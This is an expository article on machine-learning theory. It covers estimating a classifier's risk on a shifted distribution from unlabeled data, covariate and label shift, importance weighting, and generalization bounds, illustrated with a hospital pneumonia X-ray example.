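# Unbiased estimates of test risk from unlabeled data, and the performance guarantees they give under distribution shift

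## What is to be guaranteed, and why unlabeled inputs alone cannot do it

Supervised learning fits a model to labeled examples, and the standard guarantees assume that future cases will come from the same distribution as those examples. In practice the distribution often changes. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on mail from one address and then used on another mailbox, where new messages are plentiful but unlabeled. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies this setting, in which the labeled data come from one distribution, the unlabeled data come from a second, and the model has to perform on the second. One question in the field is whether one can estimate the model's average loss on the new distribution without bias, before labeling any new cases, and then turn the estimate into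 a provable bound on performance in use.

### Risk, and what held-out data estimate

Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier $f$ to read chest X-rays. The input $x$ is the image, the label $y$ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer. The pairs $(x,y)$ at this hospital follow the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$. A second hospital wants to use the same classifier. Its pairs follow the target distribution $p_T(x,y)$, and it has an archive of images without diagnoses.

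A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of $f$ under a distribution $D$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_D(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

With the zero-one loss this is the error rate. The second hospital needs a guarantee about the target risk, $R_T(f)$.

Nobody observes a risk directly. The first hospital can, however, set aside $n$ labeled patients who played no part in training and average the classifier's losses on them:

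$$\hat R_S(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

This average is an empirical risk. Each term has expectation $R_S(f)$, so the average does too, for any $n$. An estimator is unbiased when its average over repeated samples equals the quantity it estimates, so the held-out average is an unbiased estimator of the source risk. This holds only if $f$ is fixed before the sample is drawn. If $f$ was chosen in training because it did well on these same patients, the average will usually be too low.

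As an estimate of the *target* risk, the same average has a bias of

$$R_S(f)-R_T(f)=\sum_{x,y}\,[\,p_S(x,y)-p_T(x,y)\,]\;\ell(f(x),y).$$

The terms may cancel, but they need not, and a larger sample does not reduce the bias. With 10,000 held-out patients and a source error of 25%, the empirical risk has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the error at the second hospital is 34%, the estimate will be about nine points too low despite its small standard error.

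The archive of unlabeled images does contribute something, and splitting the target risk in two makes clear what:

$$R_T(f)=\sum_x p_T(x)\sum_y p_T(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

The second hospital can learn $p_T(x)$, the distribution of inputs, as accurately as it likes if it has enough images. The other factor, $p_T(y\mid x)$, is the probability that a patient with a given image has pneumonia at that hospital. The archive contains no information about this probability, no matter how many images it holds.

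### Covariate shift and label shift

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a similar example in which the season changes rather than the clinic. A pneumonia classifier is trained in August on records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same classifier flags 5% of patients. The input distribution has clearly changed, but we can't tell from this whether the classifier is still accurate or what the true rate of pneumonia is. They suspect the rate is above 5%, since a classifier trained when the disease was rare should underestimate it in doubtful cases. They write that the task is impossible without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes, and then name the two assumptions that most later work has been organized around.

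Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so $p_T(y\mid x)=p_S(y\mid x)$. This would hold exactly if local clinics looked only at the X-rays and sent the cloudy ones to the second hospital. That hospital would receive many more cloudy images, but the probability of each label given an image would not change.

Under *label shift*, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so $p_T(x\mid y)=p_S(x\mid y)$. For example, an outbreak raises the share of patients who have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same in the lungs as it did before.

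Both assumptions also need some overlap between the source and target distributions. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help with a kind of image that never occurs in the source, and assuming label shift doesn't help with a disease that is absent from the source.

Lipton and colleagues borrow a rule of thumb from Schölkopf and co-authors, which is to assume covariate shift when the input causes the label and label shift when the label causes the input. Diseases cause symptoms, so the rule favors label shift for diagnosis. If the only input were a cough, the chance of pneumonia given a cough could rise a good deal in an epidemic, whereas covariate shift assumes that this chance stays fixed. The rule does not cover every difference between hospitals. A new scanner, for example, alters how both healthy and sick lungs look, which violates label shift and usually covariate shift too.

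Either assumption, with its overlap condition, determines $p_T(y\mid x)$ once $p_S(x,y)$ and $p_T(x)$ are known. The target risk is then a suitably weighted average of source losses.

### One set of observations, two error rates

A small example shows how much depends on the choice. Let the X-ray be a single bit, with $x=1$ if the image has a shadow on the lung and $x=0$ otherwise. In the source, half the patients have pneumonia, and a shadow appears in 60% of those with it and 10% of those without. The classifier is $f(x)=x$, which predicts pneumonia whenever there is a shadow. It misses 40% of the sick and raises a false alarm for 10% of the healthy, so its source error is $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.1=25\%$.

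Shadows appear in 35% of source images and 50% of images from the second hospital. The 50% figure is the only information we have about the second hospital.

If the change is covariate shift, we can take the missing conditional probabilities from the source. About 86% of source patients with a shadow have pneumonia ($0.30/0.35$), as do about 31% of those without one ($0.20/0.65$). The classifier is therefore wrong on about 14% of the first group and 31% of the second. The two groups are equal in size in the target, so the target error is about 22.5%, slightly lower than the source error.

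If the change is label shift, shadows occur at the rate $0.6\pi+0.1(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of target patients with pneumonia. Setting this rate equal to 0.5 gives $\pi=0.8$, so the target error is $0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.1=34\%$.

| Share of patients | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, pneumonia | 30% | 42.9% | 48% |
| Shadow, no pneumonia | 5% | 7.1% | 2% |
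| No shadow, pneumonia | 20% | 15.4% | 32% |
| No shadow, no pneumonia | 45% | 34.6% | 18% |
| Error of $f$ | 25% | 22.5% | 34% |

Half the patients in both target columns have a shadow, so the archive looks the same either way. If we drop both assumptions, any error from zero to 100% is consistent with everything the two hospitals have observed. The error is zero if every target patient with a shadow has pneumonia and no one else does, and 100% if every target patient without a shadow has it and no one else does. Mixtures of these two cases produce every value in between.

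Unlabeled inputs also cannot determine which model is better. Suppose we replace $f$ with a rule that answers "pneumonia" for everyone. Under covariate shift, 58.2% of target patients are sick, so the rule's error is 41.8%, and the switch raises the error by about 19 points. Under label shift, 80% are sick, so the rule's error is 20%, and the switch lowers the error by 14 points. *After the Federation* (Zhao, 2026) generalizes this to a system that must choose between a local model and some alternatives using unlabeled inputs and the models' predictions. If $p_T(y\mid x)$ is unrestricted and the system ever picks an alternative where that alternative disagrees with the local model, the system cannot guarantee both that it does no harm and that it does some good.

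Unlabeled inputs can occasionally rule out a type of shift. In the example, no mixture of the two classes produces shadows in more than 60% of images, so a target rate of 70% would rule out label shift. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because it is compatible with any input distribution within the range of the source. The method in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) does not specify a type of shift, on the ground that unlabeled data generally cannot identify it. It instead needs two unlabeled samples from the target with different proportions of positives and the same distribution of inputs within each class. This is also an assumption, but a user may be better placed to arrange for it.

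### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the example is typical. They assume that the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ and the target input distribution $p_T(x)$ are known exactly, which is more than any real statistician knows. They show that one can then determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if these two distributions, together with the assumptions about the shift, leave exactly one possible $p_T(y\mid x)$.

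One direction is immediate, since the formula for $R_T(f)$ has no unknowns left once $p_T(y\mid x)$ is fixed. For the other, suppose two candidates remain, and write $\eta(x)$ and $\eta'(x)$ for the probability of $y=1$ under each. Build a classifier that answers 0 wherever $\eta(x)>\eta'(x)$ and 1 wherever $\eta(x)<\eta'(x)$. Wherever the candidates disagree, this classifier bets against the first. Its error under $\eta$ exceeds its error under $\eta'$ by

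$$\sum_x p_T(x)\,|\eta(x)-\eta'(x)|,$$

which is positive if the candidates differ on inputs that actually occur. The observations are the same in both cases and the errors are different, so no method can get both right. In the X-ray example, label shift makes pneumonia likelier than covariate shift does for patients with and without a shadow. The classifier from the proof therefore answers "no pneumonia" for everyone, and its error is 80% in one case and 58.2% in the other.

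Determining the error of one particular classifier can take less information than determining the error of an arbitrary one. The error of $f(x)=x$ in the example is $\tfrac12(1-\eta(1))+\tfrac12\eta(0)$, which depends only on the difference $\eta(1)-\eta(0)$. An assumption that fixed this difference would determine the error of $f$, but not the error of the classifier that predicts pneumonia for everyone.

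Garg and colleagues conclude, as a corollary, that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, one per class, whose proportions change between source and target. They add that the covariate-shift error and the label-shift error differ in this example for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. The last step of their derivation has a wrong sign, and if the source classes are balanced, a classifier that cuts midway between the curves has the same error under both assumptions. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the two errors differ. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator based on the model's confidence, which predicted target accuracy two to four times more accurately than earlier methods on a range of benchmarks. They acknowledge that it must also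 fail on some shifts.

The argument goes back at least to *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), which studies how to learn a good classifier rather than how to evaluate a given one, as Garg and colleagues do. The learner receives a labeled source sample and an unlabeled target sample. It succeeds if, with high probability, its target error is close to the lowest that any classifier in some class can achieve. The paper considers three assumptions: the two input distributions are close, some classifier in the class does well on both source and target, and covariate shift holds. If we drop either of the first two, the remaining two assumptions do not guarantee success for any algorithm that sees no target labels.

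One of their examples has inputs on a line and classifiers that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The source points are at odd multiples of a small number $\xi$, all with label 0. The target points are at the even multiples in between, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds, since no point has two labels. The input distributions are within $\xi$ of each other under a distance that compares the probabilities of intervals. Each distribution also has a threshold that classifies it perfectly. Yet the best threshold for the source has a target error of at least $1-\xi$.

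The two sets of points never overlap, and without overlap covariate shift identifies nothing. Giving every missing point a minute probability creates overlap, but a difficulty remains. Covariate shift then determines the answer if data are unlimited, as Garg and colleagues say, but a sample of realistic size will not contain the source points that matter.

Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed, which Ben-David's lecture states in full. The bound applies even under covariate shift, with a source that makes every input at least half as probable as the target does and a very simple class known to contain a perfect target classifier. The labeled source sample and the unlabeled target sample must together contain at least $\sqrt{(1-2(\epsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$ examples, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs, $\epsilon$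 the tolerated error and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. For inputs made of 64 yes-or-no features, with $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, that is more than three billion examples. The same paper shows that in some settings most of these can be unlabeled target inputs, and the labeled sample can be its ordinary size. Unlabeled inputs can therefore help a great deal, given the assumption that links them to the labels.

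### Prediction sets do not escape

A classifier can offer a weaker guarantee by returning, instead of a single answer, a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Conformal prediction, the standard way to build such sets, still uses labeled data to decide how large they must be.

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) shows how large prediction sets must be without target labels. Suppose there are $K$ classes, and the sets must contain the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every target distribution with the given inputs. One such distribution assigns labels uniformly at random, independently of the input. A set of size $m$ then contains the true label with probability $m/K$, so the average size must be at least $(1-\alpha)K$. With 100 classes and $\alpha=0.1$, that is 90 labels.

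Doula states this as a worst-case bound, but the argument also applies to easy cases when nothing ties the target labels to the source. If the labels are random, any procedure needs large sets, even with target labels. A procedure without target labels cannot distinguish this case from an easy one with the same inputs, and the size of its sets depends only on what it observes. It must therefore return the same large sets in the easy case.

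Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a result of this second kind directly, for the stricter guarantee that each class separately gets its coverage. They construct two target distributions with identical inputs. In both, a certain class occurs in a region where the model recognizes it easily, and in one of them it also occurs in a second region, where the model scores it badly. A rule that meets the guarantee under both distributions has to include the class often enough in the second region, and those inclusions are unnecessary under the distribution where the class never occurs there. More unlabeled inputs help measure the two regions more exactly, but they don't show which labels occur in them. Han and colleagues note that the result does not apply to guarantees under covariate shift, label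 shift or any other stated link between source and target, because such a link rules out one of the two distributions before any data come in.

An identifying assumption is a statement about source and target that leaves only one value of the target risk compatible with what is observable. Every guarantee on target risk without target labels depends on such an assumption, and takes the form "if the assumption holds, then with high probability the target risk is at most this bound." The second hospital can check the calculation of the bound using its archive and the first hospital's records, but to judge whether the assumption holds, it has to know something about how its patients came to differ from the first hospital's.

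## From an unbiased estimate to a performance guarantee

Once the two hospitals accept an identifying assumption, the distributions they can sample from determine the target risk of any classifier. But they have only finite samples, and they will use them to choose a classifier as well as to assess one.

The rest of the argument for a guarantee is the same under every identifying assumption. We write the target risk as a combination of expectations over distributions we have samples from, and replace the expectations with sample averages. We then bound how far these averages can be from the expectations, first for one model and then for all candidate models at once. The model with the lowest estimated risk therefore has a target risk close to that of the best candidate.

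### Rewriting the risk and estimating it

Take covariate shift, and let $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ be the importance weight of an input. Since $p_T(y\mid x)=p_S(y\mid x)$,

$$R_T(f)=\sum_{x,y}p_T(x)\,p_S(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\,[\,w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,].$$

The expectation on the right is over the first hospital's patients, whose diagnoses are on record. The unlabeled archive contributes $p_T(x)$, the numerator of the weight.

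In the one-bit X-ray example, 35% of source patients and 50% of target patients have a shadow, so $w(1)=0.50/0.35\approx1.43$ and $w(0)=0.50/0.65\approx0.77$. False alarms make up 5% of source patients and get weight 1.43, while missed cases make up 20% and get weight 0.77. The weighted sum is 22.5%, the target error found earlier under covariate shift. Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead. With weights of 1.6 for pneumonia and 0.4 for its absence, the weighted sum is 34%.

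Other assumptions lead to other formulas. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) studies a target distribution that contains a class missing from the labeled data. It expresses the target risk using one expectation over labeled examples and another over unlabeled target inputs. This technique is generally called risk rewriting.

Replacing the expectation with an average over $n$ labeled source examples gives the estimate

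$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Each term has expectation $R_T(f)$, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed model (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*).

### The deviation for one model

Unbiasedness concerns the average over repeated samples, and a hospital has one sample. A concentration inequality limits how far a single average is likely to be from its expectation. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. If the $n$ terms are independent and each lies in an interval of length $B$, then

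$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f)-R_T(f)|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{B^2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t=B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $t$ is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points of error. The weights in the X-ray example increase the range of the terms to 1.43, so $t$ is about 0.019 there.

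### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Now suppose the hospital compares many classifiers and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. In an extreme case, 1,000 classifiers each toss a coin for every patient, so each has a true error of 50%. The luckiest typically misclassifies only 34 of 100 labeled patients. Each classifier's estimate is unbiased, but choosing the lowest favors a classifier that happened to make few errors on the sample.

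This optimism has a definite direction. Write $\hat f$ for the model with the lowest estimate and $f^*$ for the candidate with the lowest target risk. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R(\hat f)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\hat R(f^*)]\;=\;R_T(f^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[R_T(\hat f)].$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat f$ minimizes the estimate, and the equality holds because $f^*$ does not depend on the sample. So, on average, the minimized empirical risk is no higher than the risk of the best candidate, which is no higher than the risk of the chosen model.

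One repair is to bound the deviation for all candidates at once. The union bound states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. With $M$ candidates, allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/M$ keeps the total at $\delta$, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives

$$\max_{f}|\hat R(f)-R_T(f)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

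For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence the numbers are as follows.

| Candidate models | Deviation, terms in [0, 1] | Deviation, terms in [0, 10] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 0.30 |

The number of candidate models has little effect on the deviation because it enters through a logarithm. Van der Laan (2026) points out in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* that the failure probability enters the same way. For 1,000 models, cutting that probability from 5% to 0.1% raises the deviation only from 0.023 to 0.027. The range of the terms has a much larger effect. If large weights stretch it from 1 to 10, the deviation grows tenfold, and reducing it to its original size takes a hundred times as many examples.

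The other repair is to hold out a sample. If the hospital chooses $\hat f$ on one part of the data and evaluates it on another, the choice of model does not depend on the second part, so the one-model bound applies. With 10,000 held-out examples and terms in [0, 1], that bound is again 0.014. If the hospital uses the held-out part to choose among 20 finalists, some of the optimism returns, and the union bound gives 0.018.

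Under distribution shift, the risk on held-out data must be rewritten in the same way as the training risk, so validation depends on the same assumption as training. Zhang and colleagues use their rewritten risk for cross-validation, and they consider this a practical advantage over methods whose settings users must choose from experience. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) studies labels that name a class to which an example does *not* belong. It recommends training with a modified objective that is biased but overfits less, and using the unbiased estimate for validation.

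### From the largest deviation to excess risk

The uniform bound also shows that minimizing the estimate is a sensible way to choose. Let $D$ be the largest value of $|\hat R(f)-R_T(f)|$ over the candidates. The excess risk of $\hat f$ is $R_T(\hat f)-R_T(f^*)$. Adding and subtracting the two estimates gives

$$R_T(\hat f)-R_T(f^*)=\underbrace{R_T(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)}_{\le D}+\underbrace{\hat R(\hat f)-\hat R(f^*)}_{\le 0}+\underbrace{\hat R(f^*)-R_T(f^*)}_{\le D}\;\le\;2D.$$

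Each of the two outer differences compares one candidate's estimated risk with its true risk, so neither can exceed $D$. The middle difference cannot be positive, because no candidate has a lower estimate than $\hat f$. The excess risk is therefore at most $2D$. With 1,000 candidates and terms in [0, 1], $2D$ is at most 0.046 with 95% probability. Zhang and colleagues use the same decomposition to prove their guarantee.

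The factor of two is slightly larger than necessary. Only $\hat f$ depends on the sample, so the one-model bound is enough for $f^*$. Splitting the 5% failure probability between the two gives a bound of $0.023+0.014=0.037$. Van der Laan's guide describes conditions under which the excess risk falls roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The rate is faster because a model close to the best one makes nearly the same predictions, so the difference between their losses varies little and a sample estimates its mean more accurately than it does either risk.

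A one-bit image allows only four classifiers: answer "pneumonia" only when there is a shadow, answer it only when there is no shadow, always answer it, or never answer it. Under covariate shift their target errors are 22.5%, 77.5%, 41.8% and 58.2%. With 10,000 source patients and the weights above, $D$ is about 0.023 with 95% probability. The best classifier's error is 19 points lower than the next best, a gap far larger than $2D$, so it will almost certainly have the lowest estimated error.

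Suppose the hospital uses these weights but the true change is label shift. The estimates still settle near the same four numbers, so the hospital picks the shadow rule. As the earlier comparison showed, always answering "pneumonia" would have been 14 points better. This excess risk is about three times the guaranteed maximum of 4.6. More source patients would make the wrong choice more certain, because $\hat R$ would get closer to a quantity that is not the test risk.

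The derivation also assumes that training finds the exact minimum. If the optimizer stops within $\epsilon$ of it, the bound becomes $2D+\epsilon$. Most training also replaces the error rate with a surrogate loss, a smoother function that an optimizer can handle, so bounding the error rate requires another inequality. For one squared surrogate loss, Zhang and colleagues show that the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate risk, with both measured relative to the best of all possible classifiers. An excess surrogate risk of 0.046 then guarantees only that the excess error rate is at most about 0.30.

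### Classes with infinitely many models

Most model classes are infinite, and $\ln M$ is then useless. What matters is how differently the models in the class can behave on a sample, and Rademacher complexity measures this. Write $g_f(x,y)$ for the weighted loss of model $f$, and let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ be random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The complexity is

$$\mathfrak{R}_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\,g_f(x_i,y_i)\Big],$$

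where the supremum is the maximum over the class, or the limit of its values if no model attains one. A class scores high if some model in it has losses that line up well with pure noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D\le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_n+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, prove a bound of this kind for weighted losses. Their proof introduces a second "ghost" sample from the source and compares the two empirical risks, which removes the unknown true risk. Exchanging the $i$-th examples of the two samples reverses the sign of the $i$-th difference but leaves the samples' joint distribution unchanged, so the differences can be multiplied by random signs without changing their distribution. Each of the two samples then contributes one $\mathfrak{R}_n$ to the bound.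 The remaining term accounts for the chance that the observed sample is unusual. Changing one example moves the largest deviation by at most $B/n$, so that deviation stays close to its average.

For a single model, the complexity is zero and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's. If a class can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, some model in it is wrong exactly where the sign is $+1$. The complexity is then about one half, and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error rate. Lu and colleagues note that over-parameterized models can fit even random labels. For a class that flexible, this uniform bound gives no guarantee, and a held-out sample is the practical way to certify the chosen model.

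Linear models with limited coefficients lie in between. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that the complexity of these models is at most $\Lambda r/\sqrt n$, where $\Lambda$ is the maximum length of the coefficient vector and $r$ that of the feature vector. If both are 1 and $n$ is 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.01, however many features there are. For an unweighted loss that lies in [0, 1] and changes no faster than the model's score, $D$ is then at most about $0.020+0.014=0.034$.

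The final bound in Zhang and colleagues has one part that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_l}$ and another that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_u}$, where $n_l$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled examples. Collecting more unlabeled inputs therefore tightens the guarantee, but only until the part that depends on $n_l$ dominates.

### An unbiased estimate that is almost always wrong

The results so far don't ensure that $D$ is small when the weights are large. Suppose that covariate shift holds and that images from a portable scanner make up 0.1% of the source and half of the target. Suppose also that a classifier is wrong on every image from the portable scanner and right on all others. Its target risk is 0.5. Each image from the portable scanner has weight $0.5/0.001=500$, so the weighted estimate has expectation $0.001\times500=0.5$, which equals the target risk.

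With 100 source patients, however, the chance of drawing no portable images is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. In those samples the estimate is zero. Most of the others contain one portable image, which contributes $500/100=5$, an estimated error rate of 500%. The average over all samples is correct, but no sample gives an estimate near 0.5.

Minimizing the estimate can also select the worse model. Suppose a second classifier is right on all portable images and wrong on 10% of the others, so its target risk is 0.05. Its estimate will usually be close to 0.05, but in about 90% of samples the first classifier has a lower estimate. Minimizing the estimate then selects the first classifier, whose excess risk is 45 percentage points.

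The empirical variance and standard error can also fail to show that an estimate is unreliable. When the sample has no portable images, all the weighted losses are zero, so their empirical variance and the naive standard error are also zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against judging convergence by the empirical variance. Here the hospital could detect the problem from the weights, which should average about 1 but average 0.5, or from the archive, where half of the images come from a scanner for which it has no labeled example.

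Hoeffding's inequality is still valid here, but with $B=500$ and 10,000 examples it allows a deviation of 6.8. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also give a bound that depends mainly on the average weight under the target, which is about 250 in this example. For one fixed model, this bound allows a deviation of about 0.80 with 10,000 examples and 0.05 with a million. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, restate a uniform bound of this type in terms of effective sample size, a measure of how much data remains usable after weighting. Cortes and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, observe that most generalization bounds do not apply to shifts with unbounded weights, and they develop some that do.

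Chatterjee and Diaconis find that a weighted average needs roughly $e^{L}$ examples, where $L$ is the average logarithm of the weight under the target, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With far fewer examples the average is unreliable for some functions, but with far more it is accurate for any function whose square has a moderate mean. For 100 independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" half the time in the source and 80% of the time in the target, $e^L$ is about 235 million. A calculation from the variance would give 23 trillion, because very rare, very large weights dominate second moments, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out.

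The $e^L$ rule is sharp only if the logarithm of the weight usually stays close to its average. The scanner example fails this condition because the logarithm is 6.2 for half the target and $-0.7$ for the other half. The rule would give about 16 examples, which is far too few. The full theorem accounts for this spread, and its upper bound becomes informative only with many thousands of examples.

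High variance also interferes with training. In *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020) study learning from complementary labels. They show that an unbiased risk estimate has an unbiased gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. But the gradient can vary so much that individual steps usually point far from the true direction. Their alternative loss accepts bias in exchange for lower variance, and it overfits less.

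### A biased estimate that is good enough

The derivation of the bound $2D$ needed only that the estimate be close to the target risk for every candidate, and did not use unbiasedness directly. Suppose that the average of $\hat R(f)$ over samples differs from $R_T(f)$ by at most $\beta$ for every candidate, and let $D'$ be the largest deviation of $\hat R(f)$ from its average over all candidates. The excess risk is then at most $2D'+2\beta$. If $\beta$ shrinks to zero as the samples grow, the guarantee is as good in the limit as for an unbiased estimate. A bias that is the same for all candidates does not affect which one is chosen.

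Practical methods usually have some bias because the hospital has to estimate the weights. The weight for a shadow is a ratio, 0.50/0.35, and the average of an estimated ratio is generally not the true ratio. If the hospital estimates the 35% from a separate sample of 100 source images, the weight will be about 2% too high on average. With 10,000 images, the bias falls to 0.02%, while the random error falls much more slowly, from about 14% to 1.4%. In this case, the bias soon matters less than the random error.

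For label shift, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues insert the risk with estimated weights into the decomposition, which separates the sampling error from the weight error. For losses in [0, 1], the weight error adds at most the length of the vector $\hat w-w$, whose entries are the errors in the class weights. Suppose that pneumonia has a target share of 80% and the hospital estimates 78%. The weights are then 1.56 and 0.44 instead of 1.6 and 0.4, and the bound on excess risk grows by about 0.057. This worst-case increase is pessimistic for the shadow rule, whose estimated error moves only from 34% to 33.4%. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) obtains a bound of the same form under covariate shift, with twice the largest deviation plus terms for the estimated weights and for the learned representation of the inputs.

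Some methods introduce bias on purpose. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that truncating large weights reduces variability but generally biases the estimate of the target risk. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* replaces the weight with a relative density ratio, which is bounded. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove that a well-chosen cap on the weights can make a kernel regression method converge faster than the exact weights do. But a cap does not make up for missing data, and in the scanner example, capping the weights at 10 gives a stable estimate that averages 0.01 when the true risk is 0.5. Either the cap has to rise with the sample size, or the inputs it affects must contribute little to the target risk.

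Gogolashvili and colleagues also discuss a case in which training on a biased risk estimate still produces a good model. If the model class contains the true regression function, ordinary unweighted training converges to that function under covariate shift. The source average remains a biased estimate of the target risk, so the hospital would have a good model but a wrong estimate of its error.

### What the guarantee covers

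The guarantee is about the average loss over the target distribution that the unlabeled inputs were drawn from. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single bound it produces. If the identifying assumption is true and the hospitals repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples, the bound would hold at least 95 times in 100 on average.

A bound on excess risk also only compares the chosen model with the best candidate. In the X-ray example, no rule based on a single bit can have an error below 22.5%, so a model with an excess risk below 0.046 could still have a target error of 27%. Zhang and colleagues call the gap between the best candidate and the best possible classifier the approximation error, and note that a learning algorithm generally has no access to it. The hospital can use the uniform bound to limit the error rate itself, since the target risk of $\hat f$ is at most $\hat R(\hat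 f)+D$. This limit may be high, however, and neither bound ensures that the model is accurate enough for clinical use.

A guarantee on average error does not protect particular patients either. The shadow rule has an average error of 22.5%, but its error rate is about twice as high for patients without a shadow as for those with one. If the overall error is 5%, a group that makes up 10% of patients could have an error of 50%, and a group that makes up 5% could have an error of 100%. A guarantee for each group requires enough data from that group. If 200 of the 10,000 labeled examples come from a group, the one-model deviation within it is 0.096 instead of 0.014, and covering 50 such groups at once raises it to 0.14. For an individual patient, the guarantee gives no probability of error beyond what membership in the target population implies.

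The target distribution is the one that produced the archive. If the second hospital buys a new scanner next winter, or an epidemic changes who comes in, its patients will follow a different distribution. The old bound will still hold for last year's patients. To get a bound for the new ones, the hospital will need new inputs and possibly a different assumption.

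## When labels given inputs are stable: reweighting the labeled data

Under covariate shift, patients with the same image have the same chance of pneumonia at both hospitals. A model's average loss on a given image is therefore also the same, and only the proportions of images in the first hospital's records are wrong for the second. Statisticians had corrected proportions by reweighting since the 1950s. They called this importance sampling and used it to average over distributions they could not easily sample from. Shimodaira applied the idea to prediction in 2000, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) reviews the methods that grew out of it.

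### The weighted risk, line by line

The weighted formula for the target risk rests on two assumptions, and each enters at a different step. We first multiply and divide every term of the target risk by $p_S(x)$:

$$R_T(f)=\sum_{x,y}\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,p_S(x)\,p_T(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

This line needs overlapping support, meaning that $p_S(x)>0$ for every input that occurs in the target. We then replace $p_T(y\mid x)$ with $p_S(y\mid x)$, which is the only use of covariate shift:

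$$R_T(f)=\sum_{x,y}w(x)\,p_S(x)\,p_S(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_S[\,w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,].$$

As before, $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is the importance weight.

Suppose 90% of the first hospital's patients are outpatients (group A) and 10% are inpatients (group B), while the second hospital has 50% of each. Within each group, images have the same distribution at both hospitals. The classifier is wrong on 5% of outpatients and 30% of inpatients. Its source risk is $0.9\times5\%+0.1\times30\%=7.5\%$, and its target risk is $0.5\times5\%+0.5\times30\%=17.5\%$. The weights are $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ for outpatients and $0.5/0.1=5$ for inpatients. Applying them to the source errors gives the target risk, $0.9\times0.56\times5\%+0.1\times5\times30\%\approx17.5\%$.

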